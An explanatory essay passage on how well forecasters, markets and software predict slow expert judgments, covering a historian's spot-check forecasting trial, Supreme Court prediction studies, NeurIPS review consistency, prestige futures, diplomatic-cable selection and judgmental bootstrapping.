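| Aggregate forecast | 68% | 6 points | −2.77 | 1.65 |

In this example, the forecasters provide 1.65/1.89, or about 87%, of the information that Van Nostrand provides. The actual forecasters must have provided about the same share, because the organisers put their cost at 120% of hers, and 87% divided by 120% is about 73%. By this measure, the forecasters nearly matched her research but cost a fifth more.

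For the crowdworkers, the benefit was negative, because their aggregate gave the centre of Van Nostrand's verdicts less probability than did her own priors, which were three-minute guesses. Yet their average log score was very slightly better than that of her priors. The organisers tentatively suggest that the crowdworkers were worse at predicting the centre of her verdicts but sometimes better at predicting the spread.

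The 87% depends heavily on how confident Van Nostrand was. Her verdict is scored at its own centre, so it never counts as wrong, and it gains more the narrower it is. If the verdict in the table had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, her gain would fall to 1.19, and the same forecasts would provide 138% as much information as she did. This matters because, as she writes in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019), she stopped work on several claims after an hour while still very uncertain, since narrowing the range would have taken much longer.

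The cost figure is just as uncertain. The organisers estimated it from a survey of the participants, counting both the value of their time and the good they might otherwise have done with it. They estimated that each forecaster spent an average of 30 minutes per claim. If all 19 had spent that long on every claim, the total would be nine and a half hours per claim, compared with Van Nostrand's 45 minutes. The 120% figure can be right only if far fewer people worked on a typical claim, or if the organisers valued an hour of a forecaster's time at much less than an hour of hers. The figure also leaves out the organisers' own work in preparing the questions and filtering the comments.

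Some corrections would favour the forecasters. Van Nostrand kept no exact record, but she guessed that their sources saved her between nothing and an hour per question. If they saved her 30 minutes on average, the same research would have taken her 75 minutes without their help instead of 45. Assuming the organisers based her cost on the time she actually spent, the forecasters' relative cost would then fall from 120% to 72%, and the benefit-cost ratio would rise to about 1.2. Hiring fewer forecasters would also have saved money, because the later ones added little.

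The organisers did not think the exact ratio mattered much, partly because Van Nostrand's time was fairly cheap. If an expert charged four times as much and forecasters could predict that expert equally well, the ratio would be about 2.9. Even a ratio below 1 can be acceptable when the expert has no more time available, since forecasters can work on many questions in parallel.

An organiser with money to spend could instead hire more researchers and pay them according to the quality of their work. This is simpler, and a hired researcher can explain a conclusion at length or notice that the question is a bad one. Forecasting has other advantages: forecasters can see the current best guess and try to beat it, and their scores build up a record of who is reliable. The exploration had no group of hired researchers, so it cannot show which approach gives more for the money.

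### Did the forecasters influence the verdicts?

The forecasters' predictions may have looked better than they were, because Van Nostrand already had the forecasters' sources when she began her research. People who reason from the same sources tend to agree, whether or not those sources give a fair picture.

The organisers' filter removed forecasters' conclusions but could not correct for their choice of evidence. One forecaster wrote that the claim about Britain's laws seemed "more likely to be true than not", and argued that the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the arbitrary power of the monarch and gentry and strengthened the merchants. Van Nostrand's version left out the opinion but kept the sentence about the two events. That sentence contains no forecast, but it supports the claim, so a reader of the filtered list could probably guess which way the forecaster leaned.

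Suppose that ten facts bear on a claim, five for it and five against, and that each fact doubles or halves the odds. Anyone who starts from even odds and weighs all ten will end at 50%. But if the forecasters find four of the supporting facts and only one of the opposing ones, and Van Nostrand relies on their list, she will reach odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. Forecasters who reason from the same list will also say 89%. Their prediction will look almost perfect, even though the full evidence supports only 50%.

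The payments may have encouraged this kind of influence. Forecasters earned more by beating the aggregate, so anyone who shared a good source helped their competitors and reduced their own reward. Several still wrote detailed comments, possibly because they knew Van Nostrand would read them. A comment that moves her verdict towards its author's forecast raises the author's score. Nothing suggests that anyone tried to mislead her, but some forecasters probably would if the prizes were larger.

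The organisers had good reason to hide the numbers. People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even when they know it has nothing to do with the question, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

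Forecasts of a verdict are harder to ignore than a random number, because other people's estimates are often evidence. Suppose a reviewer gives a grant proposal 4 out of 10, learns that several colleagues put it at 7, and raises the score to 5. The revision is sensible if the colleagues judged the proposal carefully. But if they were only guessing what the reviewer would say, the new score may be no better than the old one, and their guesses will look more accurate than they were.

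Van Nostrand changed none of her eight verdicts after seeing the forecasts. This is mildly reassuring but a weak test of anchoring. She had already committed to an answer, and on most claims the aggregate forecast was probably close enough to it that she had little reason to change her verdict. It also cannot show what effect the comments had on her verdicts, since she read the comments before she started.

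An organiser could measure the effect of the comments by giving Van Nostrand the forecasters' sources for a random half of the claims and having her research the other half alone. The forecasters would not know which claims were in which half. If the forecasts were much closer to her verdicts when she had the sources, the difference would show how much the sources influenced her. But eight claims would be far too few. Suppose her verdicts differ from the aggregate by 10 points on average when she works alone and by 7 when she has the sources, with a standard deviation of 8 points in both cases. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would then require about 110 claims in each half, which would take her about 165 hours at 45 minutes per claim.

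The organisers proposed a different follow-up that would hide the comments from Van Nostrand and use questions with known answers, which would also show how often she was right.

### How reliable was the expert?

Every score in the exploration takes Van Nostrand's verdict as correct. The tests of her consistency give some support for this, but less than the organisers' summary suggests. She researched two claims for three more hours, but considered the draw of those two unlucky. Both were narrow factual questions with little relevant material, so extra time was less likely to change her mind about them than about any of the others. For the other six claims, she only reread her own notes. This shows that she turned the same notes into similar numbers a week later, but not that a fresh search, or another researcher, would have led to the same conclusion.

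The subject also made reliable verdicts difficult. In *How's that Epistemic Spot Check Project Coming?*, Van Nostrand complains that Landes makes large claims without supporting them in the parts she read, and that her own research left her more confused. Scholars disagreed even on whether Britain's patent protection had been strong or weak. She worried that there was data that would settle all of the questions and that she had failed to find it.

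Mistakes can also enter before the research begins. In the first of two earlier rounds, on Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome*, Van Nostrand misread one of the claims. Harper wrote that the Roman population had grown mainly because of high fertility, not falling mortality, but she asked the forecasters about the reverse claim, that it had grown because death rates fell. She noticed only when she wrote up the results, after giving her version a probability of 80% to 100%. She argued that the two claims were not quite opposites, since hers was about changes over time within Rome. Still, anyone who used the forecasts to judge Harper's accuracy on this point would have relied on answers to a different question.

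### Scaling up

These schemes are attractive because the expert audits only a small share of the questions, but the exploration did not test this feature. Van Nostrand judged eight of the ten claims, so the forecasts could have spared her at most two. With 100 questions, as in Samantha's case, forecasters might give each one less thought, and the exploration provides no evidence on how much that would reduce accuracy.

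The second round, on Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*, came closest to a trial of unaudited forecasts. Van Nostrand published the forecasters' predictions for five claims that she had not checked. The forecasters gave a range of 32% to 94% for the claim that new coins almost stopped reaching Britain at the start of the fifth century, and 30% to 64% for the claim that Roman pottery before 400 AD was uniform and of high quality. Ranges that wide are of little use to a reader. Van Nostrand wrote at the time that the predictions had not been very accurate so far, and that whether they were useful at all depended on how one weighted the questions.

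The results for *The Unbound Prometheus* were much better than those of the previous round. The organisers may have improved the method, and the forecasters may have learned how Van Nostrand thinks. But this was only one round with a handful of claims, and another could easily have gone differently.

Van Nostrand started another round, on James Scott's *Against the Grain*. She liked the book because it supports its broad arguments with specific claims that she could check in a reasonable time. The round went on hold when the organisers decided to rework the project. She could not research the claims in the meantime, because that would have ruined them as forecasting questions. No replication with Van Nostrand or a similar researcher seems to have followed. Stuhlmüller's 2020 competition also asked people to predict one expert, but they predicted how Rohin Shah would revise a single forecast,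 so there was no batch of claims for the organiser to sample.

Grantmaking would be an obvious place to try again, because a funder's staff can study only some applications in depth. The organisers suggested a modest version in which student groups would predict the conclusions of a large foundation's published reports. As an example of how forecasting could fail, they described a venture capitalist who backs one start-up in 100. A crowd that always predicts rejection would be right 99% of the time but would miss the one company that might earn more than everything else in the portfolio. In the exploration, the claims that Van Nostrand rated as important were no harder to predict than the others, but eight historical claims are too few to show whether the same would be true of grants.

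No published trial appears to have used a crowd to predict a grantmaker's verdicts in this way. Later related work takes a different approach. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, plans in its *Grant Proposal* to compare those experts' ratings with those of language models. *Predicting The Past* (2026) argues for tournaments in which people make predictions about history. These would be close to what Van Nostrand's forecasters did, but could use newly discovered evidence as well as a researcher's opinion to decide who was right.

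## How predictable are the verdicts of courts, reviewers and historians?

Van Nostrand's eight verdicts were too few to show how predictable careful judgment is in general, but other experts leave much longer records. The US Supreme Court decides about 60 cases a year, scientific conferences accept or reject thousands of papers, and government historians choose which of millions of documents to publish. With records this long, a researcher can compare forecasters' accuracy with that of a crude rule, such as always predicting the most common verdict, and sometimes with the best achievable score.

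### Lawyers against a statistical model

The Supreme Court mostly reviews the decisions of lower courts, and nearly every verdict either affirms or reverses the lower court. In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) ran a contest to predict the verdicts of the term that began in October 2002. It set 83 legal experts against a statistical model, and all predictions were due before the lawyers argued the case.

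The model was a set of classification trees, which are chains of simple questions that end in a prediction. The researchers fitted the trees to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. For each new case, the model used six facts: the appeals court it came from, its subject area, the type of party bringing the appeal, the type of party opposing it, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional. Because the model ignored the legal arguments, it predicted that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would vote to reverse in both of two cases about affirmative action at the University of Michigan. She did so in the case about undergraduate admissions but not in the one about the law school.

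The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. Each predicted only cases in their own field, without consulting the others, and could use any information they liked.

The model correctly predicted 51 of 68 cases, or 75%. The experts got 101 of their 171 predictions right, or 59%. They did better as a group, since the majority was right in 66% of the 61 cases where most of them agreed. The other seven cases had only two experts, who disagreed. If a third expert had broken those ties with the usual accuracy, the majority would have been right in about 65% of all cases. The gap of about 10 points between the model and the majority could easily be luck.

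Martin and colleagues did not report how well a forecaster would have done by always predicting reversal. Over several decades, that rule has been right in about 63% of cases, because the justices tend to take cases they suspect the lower court got wrong. In a typical term, someone who knew no law could therefore have beaten the individual experts and nearly matched their majorities by using it.

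Yet the experts were slightly better than the model at predicting individual votes, with 67.9% right against 66.7%. They predicted fewer case outcomes correctly because they did worst on O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, and best on the most liberal and most conservative justices. In a case that splits five to four, a forecaster can get eight votes right and still name the wrong winner.

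The experts' knowledge did help in cases on judicial power, which were mostly about narrow points of procedure. The question in *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* was whether a defendant could move a certain kind of lawsuit from a state court to a federal one. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would affirm unanimously, while the model predicted a five-to-four reversal. There were only eight such cases, but the experts' advantage makes sense because the answer probably depended on the wording of a statute, which was not an input to the model.

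### A crowd of thousands

In 2009, the law professor Josh Blackman started FantasySCOTUS, a free online game in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analysed six terms of the game, covering 7,284 players and 425 cases. Players could revise their predictions until the day of the decision, so they knew much more than Ruger's experts, including how the oral argument had gone.

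Always predicting reversal would have been right in 64.6% of these cases. A simple majority of the players was right in 66.4%, or only about eight more cases in six years. Following the player with the best record so far, among those who had predicted at least five cases, raised accuracy to 72.8%.

The figure usually quoted from this research is 80.8%, the accuracy of the best of 277,201 methods that Katz and colleagues tested for choosing and weighting players. It used the 22 highest-ranked players with at least five cases behind them, and gave each about 10% less weight than the player one rank above. Each simulated forecast used only what the players had done before that case, but nobody could have known in 2011 which method would do best. The average method beat the crude rule by 9.5 points, reaching about 74%, which is a better estimate of what an organiser could have expected from a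 sensible method chosen in advance.

Most of the benefit came from selecting players, and having many of them added little. The typical player took part in a single term and only six took part in all of them, so most of the full crowd had no track record. In the exploration with Van Nostrand, 19 recruits did much better than a group hired online, which supports the same conclusion.

Blackman recalls on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right, and says that interest in the game has faded, partly because the Court has become more predictable. Some of the money has moved to real betting. Traders staked about $10 million on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the challenge to President Trump's tariffs. They gave the government roughly a 40% chance of winning on the morning of the oral argument in November 2025 and about 25% afterwards. The government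 lost in February 2026.

### Language models and hindsight

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports the best recent result for software. Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the model received a structured summary of the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the oral argument, and estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. It predicted 82% of cases correctly in the 2024 term, compared with 76% for FantasySCOTUS players and 73% for always predicting reversal.

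Stiglitz turned nine votes into a verdict by simulating each case 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together. If nine justices each have a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a majority for reversal is 73% when they vote independently but only 60% when they always vote as a block.

| Term | Forecaster | Cases right | Always predicting reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
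| 2002 | Individual legal experts | 59% | About 63% in a typical term |
| 2002 | Classification trees | 75% | About 63% in a typical term |
| 2011–2016 | FantasySCOTUS, simple majority | 66% | 65% |
| 2011–2016 | FantasySCOTUS, average of 277,201 methods | 74% | 65% |
| 2024 | FantasySCOTUS | 76% | 73% |
| 2024 | Stiglitz's language model | 82% | 73% |

The 2024 term had fewer than 60 cases, so the language model's lead amounted to about three cases over the players and about five over the crude rule. With a sample that small, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The players were better at predicting individual votes, getting 81% right against the model's 74%, though they could follow the news until the day of the decision, while the model's information ended at the oral argument.

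Stiglitz's model also gives probabilities, and its Brier score on votes was 0.17 (lower is better). Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time. A forecaster who always gives reversal a 65% chance would be harder to beat, scoring 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. The model's score is still better than that, but by a much smaller margin.

When a model is tested on past cases, its training data must not include the verdicts. Stiglitz took the training cases only from earlier terms and used Llama 3.1, which was released in July 2024, before the test term began. The outcomes could still have leaked through the case summaries, which Stiglitz generated with other, more advanced language models. If those models' training data covered the decisions, their descriptions of what was at stake could contain hints of the outcome.

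Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not work well. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives the example of a claimant suing the Social Security Administration in a federal appeals court. The researchers asked a model to predict the result as of December 2017, two months before the decision. Told to respect that date, the model gave the claimant no chance, and the claimant did lose, but all five claims supporting its answer described the court's ruling. When the model was allowed to search for documents, the ruling came in again through court records. A stricter procedure that blocked records from after the date gave the claimant a 15% chance, which scores slightly worse but was a real forecast.

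The wording and position of the instruction also matter. According to *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), models leak less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that the date is today, although the two instructions mean the same thing. They also leak less when the instruction comes before the question rather than after it. A model that properly applied the cutoff would not be affected by these details.

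The safest way to test whether models can predict verdicts is to use models released before the verdicts. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case argued in the 2025 term. All four came out before that term began, so they could have learned the results only by searching for them. The paper found that the usual accuracy figures overstate the models' skill. Much of their success with individual justices came from knowing who is liberal and who is conservative, and they predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court then decided on narrow technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a less formal test with a similar result. A popular model that read the briefs from the 2024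 term predicted unanimity in 21% of cases, but the justices were unanimous in 42%. Newer models may do better. Good Judgment Open and *The Economist* ran a contest between human forecasters and language models, the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, which avoided the problem of hindsight because everyone had to predict cases that were still pending.

Some kinds of case are much easier to predict than others. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the decisions that the Court released in June, when it usually announces its most controversial ones, probably because those divide the justices along familiar lines. The model did worst on criminal procedure, and without those cases its overall accuracy would have been 87%. Oral argument improved predictions for Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor by more than ten percentage points but made almost no difference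 for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. Oral argument can also mislead forecasters. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, about police access to the location records of mobile phones, reporters expected the justices to side with the police, but the Court ruled six to three that obtaining the records was a search under the Constitution (Feldman, 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*).

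### When the experts disagree with themselves

Nobody knows how close 82% is to the best possible score, because the Supreme Court never decides the same case twice. Scientific conferences, however, sometimes judge the same paper twice. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has on two occasions sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that didn't know each other's decisions.

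In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the NeurIPS machine learning conference, had two committees independently review the same 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. In 2021, Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23%. In both years, one committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted.

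These disagreements limit how well anybody can predict a committee's decision. Suppose a forecaster knows everything about a paper, including the probability q that a randomly chosen committee will accept it, but not what this particular committee will do. The forecaster's best prediction is q, which has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). Two committees disagree about the paper with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice that score. Averaged over all the papers, the best possible Brier score is therefore half the rate of disagreement, or 0.13 for 2014.

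The committees accepted about 26% of the papers, so a forecaster who gave every paper a 26% chance would have scored 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Knowing everything about each paper would have improved that score only to 0.13, so about two thirds of the variation in verdicts is luck that no forecaster can predict.

The limit on the percentage of correct predictions also depends on how luck is spread across papers. The 2014 results fit both of the invented conferences below almost exactly.

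| | Conference A | Conference B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 52% are toss-ups, and every committee rejects the other 48% | 15% are strong, with an 85% chance of acceptance, and 85% are weak, with a 15% chance |
| Accepted | 26% | 25.5% |
| Committees disagree | 26% | 25.5% |
| Best possible accuracy | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy of always predicting rejection | 74% | 74.5% |

At Conference A, a perfectly informed forecaster is right about all the hopeless papers and half the toss-ups, or 74% overall. Someone who has read nothing and predicts rejection every time does equally well. At Conference B, perfect information raises accuracy by about ten percentage points over always predicting rejection. The real ceiling on accuracy for 2014 must lie between roughly 74% and 85%, because these two conferences are close to the extremes that a 26% rate of disagreement allows. A forecaster who got 80% right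 might have been close to that ceiling, though the figure looks mediocre out of context.

An organiser can sometimes raise the best possible forecasting accuracy by making the verdict more reliable. If three committees judged each paper and the majority decided, that accuracy would rise from 85% to 94% at Conference B. It would stay at 74% at Conference A, because the majority of three coin tosses is as unpredictable as a single toss.

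The limit on a forecaster's accuracy also depends on what they know about the judges. Someone who knew which reviewers had a paper, and what they liked, could exceed the limit for a randomly chosen committee. In American appeals courts, a panel of judges usually hears each case, and courts vary widely in how early they announce the panel. Stiglitz notes that the court for the District of Columbia does so about two months before the argument, while three others wait until the morning of the argument.

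With a single expert, the only inconsistency that matters is between the expert's own answers to the same question. An organiser could measure it by repeating some questions in a later batch, after the expert has forgotten the first answers. When verdicts are probabilities, the lowest squared error a forecaster can achieve is half the average squared difference between the two answers. If an expert's answers typically differ by 10 points, the minimum is 0.1²/2, or 0.005. Van Nostrand's second look at six of her claims was only a mild version of this test.

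### Markets that somebody has to settle

LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, holds an annual review in which members vote on the best posts from at least a year earlier. The delay is meant to give people time to see which ideas lasted. When a new post becomes popular enough, the site opens a market on Manifold, a platform for betting with play money, on whether the post will finish in the top fifty. The price shows what traders expect members to conclude after a year's reflection. This is one of the few ongoing attempts to forecast slow judgment on a large scale.

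A published score for the whole set of markets is hard to find, but a baseline for them to beat is easy to calculate. Each market opens at 14%, so if 14% of the posts reach the top fifty, leaving every price unchanged would give a Brier score of 0.14 × 0.86, or about 0.12. The markets would also have to beat a simple forecast from each post's popularity when it was new, since members who liked a post then will probably vote for it later. Even good scores would need careful interpretation, because voters can see the prices and can bet on the posts they mean to vote for.

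On most Manifold markets, whoever wrote the question decides the answer. This allows questions that no public source could settle, such as whether the question writer will enjoy a novel or find an argument convincing. Manifold's prices have been fairly well calibrated overall, but this record mixes questions about elections and sports with questions about somebody's opinion, so it does not show whether traders are good at predicting opinions. Calibration is also measured against whatever the question writer decided, even if that decision was wrong.

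Even when more money is at stake, someone still has to judge the outcome. In 2025, traders on Polymarket, which uses real money, bet well over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June, he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token, who settled the market as "no". These voters can also bet on the result, which is the danger Buterin saw in his moderator Doug.

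### Betting on future historians

In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that students, journalists and grant funders in effect pay for association with prestigious scientists. He thinks current prestige is a poor measure because academics trade favours and play politics, and that historians looking back with plenty of time could judge better. He therefore proposes markets in the prestige that later historians will assign to today's papers, and wants people to treat the prices as the best current estimate.

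Each paper would have a small chance of selection for review in, say, 30 years. If it were selected, several independent groups of historians would study its influence and rank it against other papers of its time by how prestigious it should have been, given its importance, its originality and the influence it could have had with more attention. The median of their rankings would be the official verdict. An asset tied to the paper would pay according to its rank, and bets on unreviewed papers would be void. Traders who didn't want to wait 30 years could sell the asset, as they can with long-term bonds.

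Journals and universities could use the prices immediately. A journal could open a market on how each submission would rank if published, and accept those with the highest prices. To keep the historians honest, another generation would judge perhaps a third of their rankings 30 years later, and the historians would gain or lose money and status depending on the result.

A later post, *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, starts with markets in individual researchers instead of papers and suggests that historians might review about 1% of them. It also explains how a modest fund could eventually pay for a great deal of this research, since a dollar grows to about a million in 204 years at the 7% a year that American shares have returned after inflation. But traders have little reason to study a paper closely when a bet ties up their money for decades and has a 1% chance of counting, unless a sponsor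 adds a generous subsidy.

Hanson's scheme works only if historians' verdicts can be predicted decades in advance. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that they cannot, even by an observer who knew everything that had happened so far. The importance of an event depends on what follows from it and what later generations care about. Nobody in July 1789 could have grasped the full significance of the storming of the Bastille without foreseeing the French Revolution and its effect on later ideas about political power.

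### Two million cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested Danto's argument on 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, State Department historians included 1,723 of these cables, fewer than one in a thousand, in the official record of US foreign policy.

The researchers first estimated how important each cable had seemed to the people who wrote it, using 22 labels such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. They then trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 to predict which ones historians had chosen. This model could also use the text's subject matter and thousands of other details. The researchers tested how well both methods identified the historians' choices among the cables from 1979.

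| 1979 cables | Writers' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen, but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Neither flagged nor chosen | 320,733 | 321,313 |

Both methods flagged too many cables mainly because the historians chose so few. Only 168 of the 321,654 cables from 1979 are in the record. A method that recognised 90% of those and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would find 151 important cables and more than 3,200 unimportant ones. Another weakness of the writers' labels is that they measure urgency and secrecy. The cables they wrongly ranked highest were nearly always secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Such messages matter a great deal when they are sent, but many have no lasting effect.

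The trained model made fewer of these mistakes because it also used the cable's subject. It ranked a cable about Saddam Hussein's grip on Iraq in the top 0.03%, although the writer had marked it as neither urgent nor restricted. Some of its errors were near misses, since 83 of the 173 cables it wrongly flagged dealt with the same subjects as cables the historians chose. The historians had no reason to print every message about one negotiation, and they had probably not read all two million cables.

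The missed cables are a bigger problem for Hanson. One of the lowest-ranked documents among the historians' choices was part of a review of the State Department's policy against employing gay people. It was unclassified and filed as an administrative matter, and the record for those years contains no other document like it. A model that learns from historians' past choices can identify another arms negotiation, but it cannot predict that a later generation will care about something earlier historians ignored. The same limit would apply to a scientific paper that founded a new field, which is the kind of paper Hanson's markets ought to reward early.

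In other respects, the cables were a harder test than Hanson's markets would face. A market would set a probability for each document instead of flagging some of them. The historians chose about 13.5% of the cables that the model flagged, compared with 0.05% of all cables, so a price of 13.5% on each flagged cable would have been accurate and very informative. Hanson's historians would also rank every paper in a random sample, so traders would not be searching for one document in 2,000. And traders can read a paper and talk to people in the field, while the model worked from labels and word patterns.

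Risi and colleagues suggest using such a model to draw up a shortlist for historians. If it flagged more cables, it might find over 80% of the ones historians would choose, but they would have many more false alarms to discard. The researchers also ask how far historians would agree with one another about which cables matter, and nobody has measured this. Hanson's proposed first step would provide that kind of evidence. He would pay separate teams to rank scholarly work that is 30 to 300 years old and compare their answers. If two teams agreed no better than the NeurIPS committees, many of the model's errors would come from disagreement among historians, and no market could remove those errors.

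## Can software learn an expert's considered judgment?

The software that predicted Supreme Court cases and diplomatic cables learned from the past choices of whole institutions. Software can also imitate a single expert's judgment, and psychologists were doing this long before language models existed. In a method called judgmental bootstrapping, they fitted a simple formula to reproduce an expert's past decisions as closely as possible, then applied it to new cases.

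### A formula in place of a clinician

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had seen the results of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire scored on 11 scales, and had rated each patient from least to most psychotic in 11 steps. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed about half of the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

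For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression of the form

predicted rating = a + b₁ × (score on scale 1) + … + b₁₁ × (score on scale 11).

The method chooses the weights (the b's) that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings. A large weight means the psychologist's ratings depend heavily on that scale. The calculation doesn't use the diagnoses, so the formula captures only how the psychologist rates patients.

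Twenty-five of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were built to imitate. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

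The formulas were more accurate than the experts because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may give the same profile a 6 one day and an 8 the next, while a formula always gives it the same score. If the part of the expert's ratings that the formula doesn't capture is random, the expert's correlation with the truth equals the formula's correlation with the truth multiplied by Rₛ, the correlation between the formula and the expert's ratings. So if an expert's ratings correlate at 0.40 with the truth and at 0.80 with the formula, the formula will correlate with the truth at 0.40/0.80 = 0.50.

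Some of what the formula misses may be real insight, however, such as noticing that two scores mean something in combination that neither means alone. The full equation allows for this:

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best possible linear formula, and G is the correlation between that formula and the expert's. C measures how closely the expert's departures from their own formula match the best formula's errors, so it measures insight that a linear formula cannot express. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Removing inconsistency added about 0.07 to the correlation and losing the extra insight subtracted about 0.05, for a net gain of roughly 0.03.

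A formula fitted to a psychologist's ratings keeps that psychologist's systematic errors, such as reliance on a useless scale. The typical formula of this kind reached a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.46 for a regression fitted directly to the diagnoses. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35. A formula fitted to that average did not improve on it, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

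The formula predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist did, but Rₛ measures how well it predicted the psychologist's own verdict. A correlation of 0.77 means that the formula accounts for about 59% of the variation in the typical psychologist's ratings. Much of the remainder is probably noise that no forecaster could predict, as with the conference committees that disagreed about the same papers.

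### How much of the gain comes from expertise?

Graduate admissions at the University of Oregon gave a similar result in 1971. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that the admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students, in a comparison of just 23 students. A formula built to imitate the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25 with the later faculty ratings.

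Dawes then tested whether the copied weights were better than arbitrary ones. For each of five tasks, he and a colleague created 10,000 formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor's effect, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every factor equal weight. The table shows the correlations with the true outcome.

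| Task | Judge | Formula copied from judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

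Random weights did about as well on average as the weights copied from the judges, and equal weights always did better. The formulas' accuracy therefore seems to depend little on the judges' ideas about how much each factor matters. According to Dawes, experts contribute by knowing which factors to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In one experiment, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

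The gains are also smaller for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found that replacing a judge with a formula raised the correlation with the truth by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices, who were mostly students, and 0.03 for experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth) reports gains of 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. The gain may be smaller for experts because a linear formula discards more of what they know; the average value of C in that paper was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices.

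### Using quick answers to predict slow ones

A regression needs cases that somebody has already turned into numbers, and historical claims and research papers do not come as sets of scores. It also needs many past verdicts, each of which may take hours to produce. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to get around this second problem by collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones.

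A doctor's impression after 30 seconds is often close to their conclusion after a full examination, and it costs far less. Suppose a slow judgment costs $100 and a fast one $1. A budget of $10,000 then buys either 100 slow judgments or 50 slow ones and 5,000 fast ones. The second option will be more useful if software can learn when fast judgments match slow ones.

The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers who wanted to practise estimating probabilities. Each judgment was a participant's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. Some statements, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms", required rough calculation, and participants could not look anything up. Others were claims by American politicians and journalists, which participants could research online.

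Each person answered the same question at three time limits. For estimation, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and 180 more to finish. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Even the slowest judgments therefore took at most about four minutes for estimation and eight for political claims, and participants could stop sooner.

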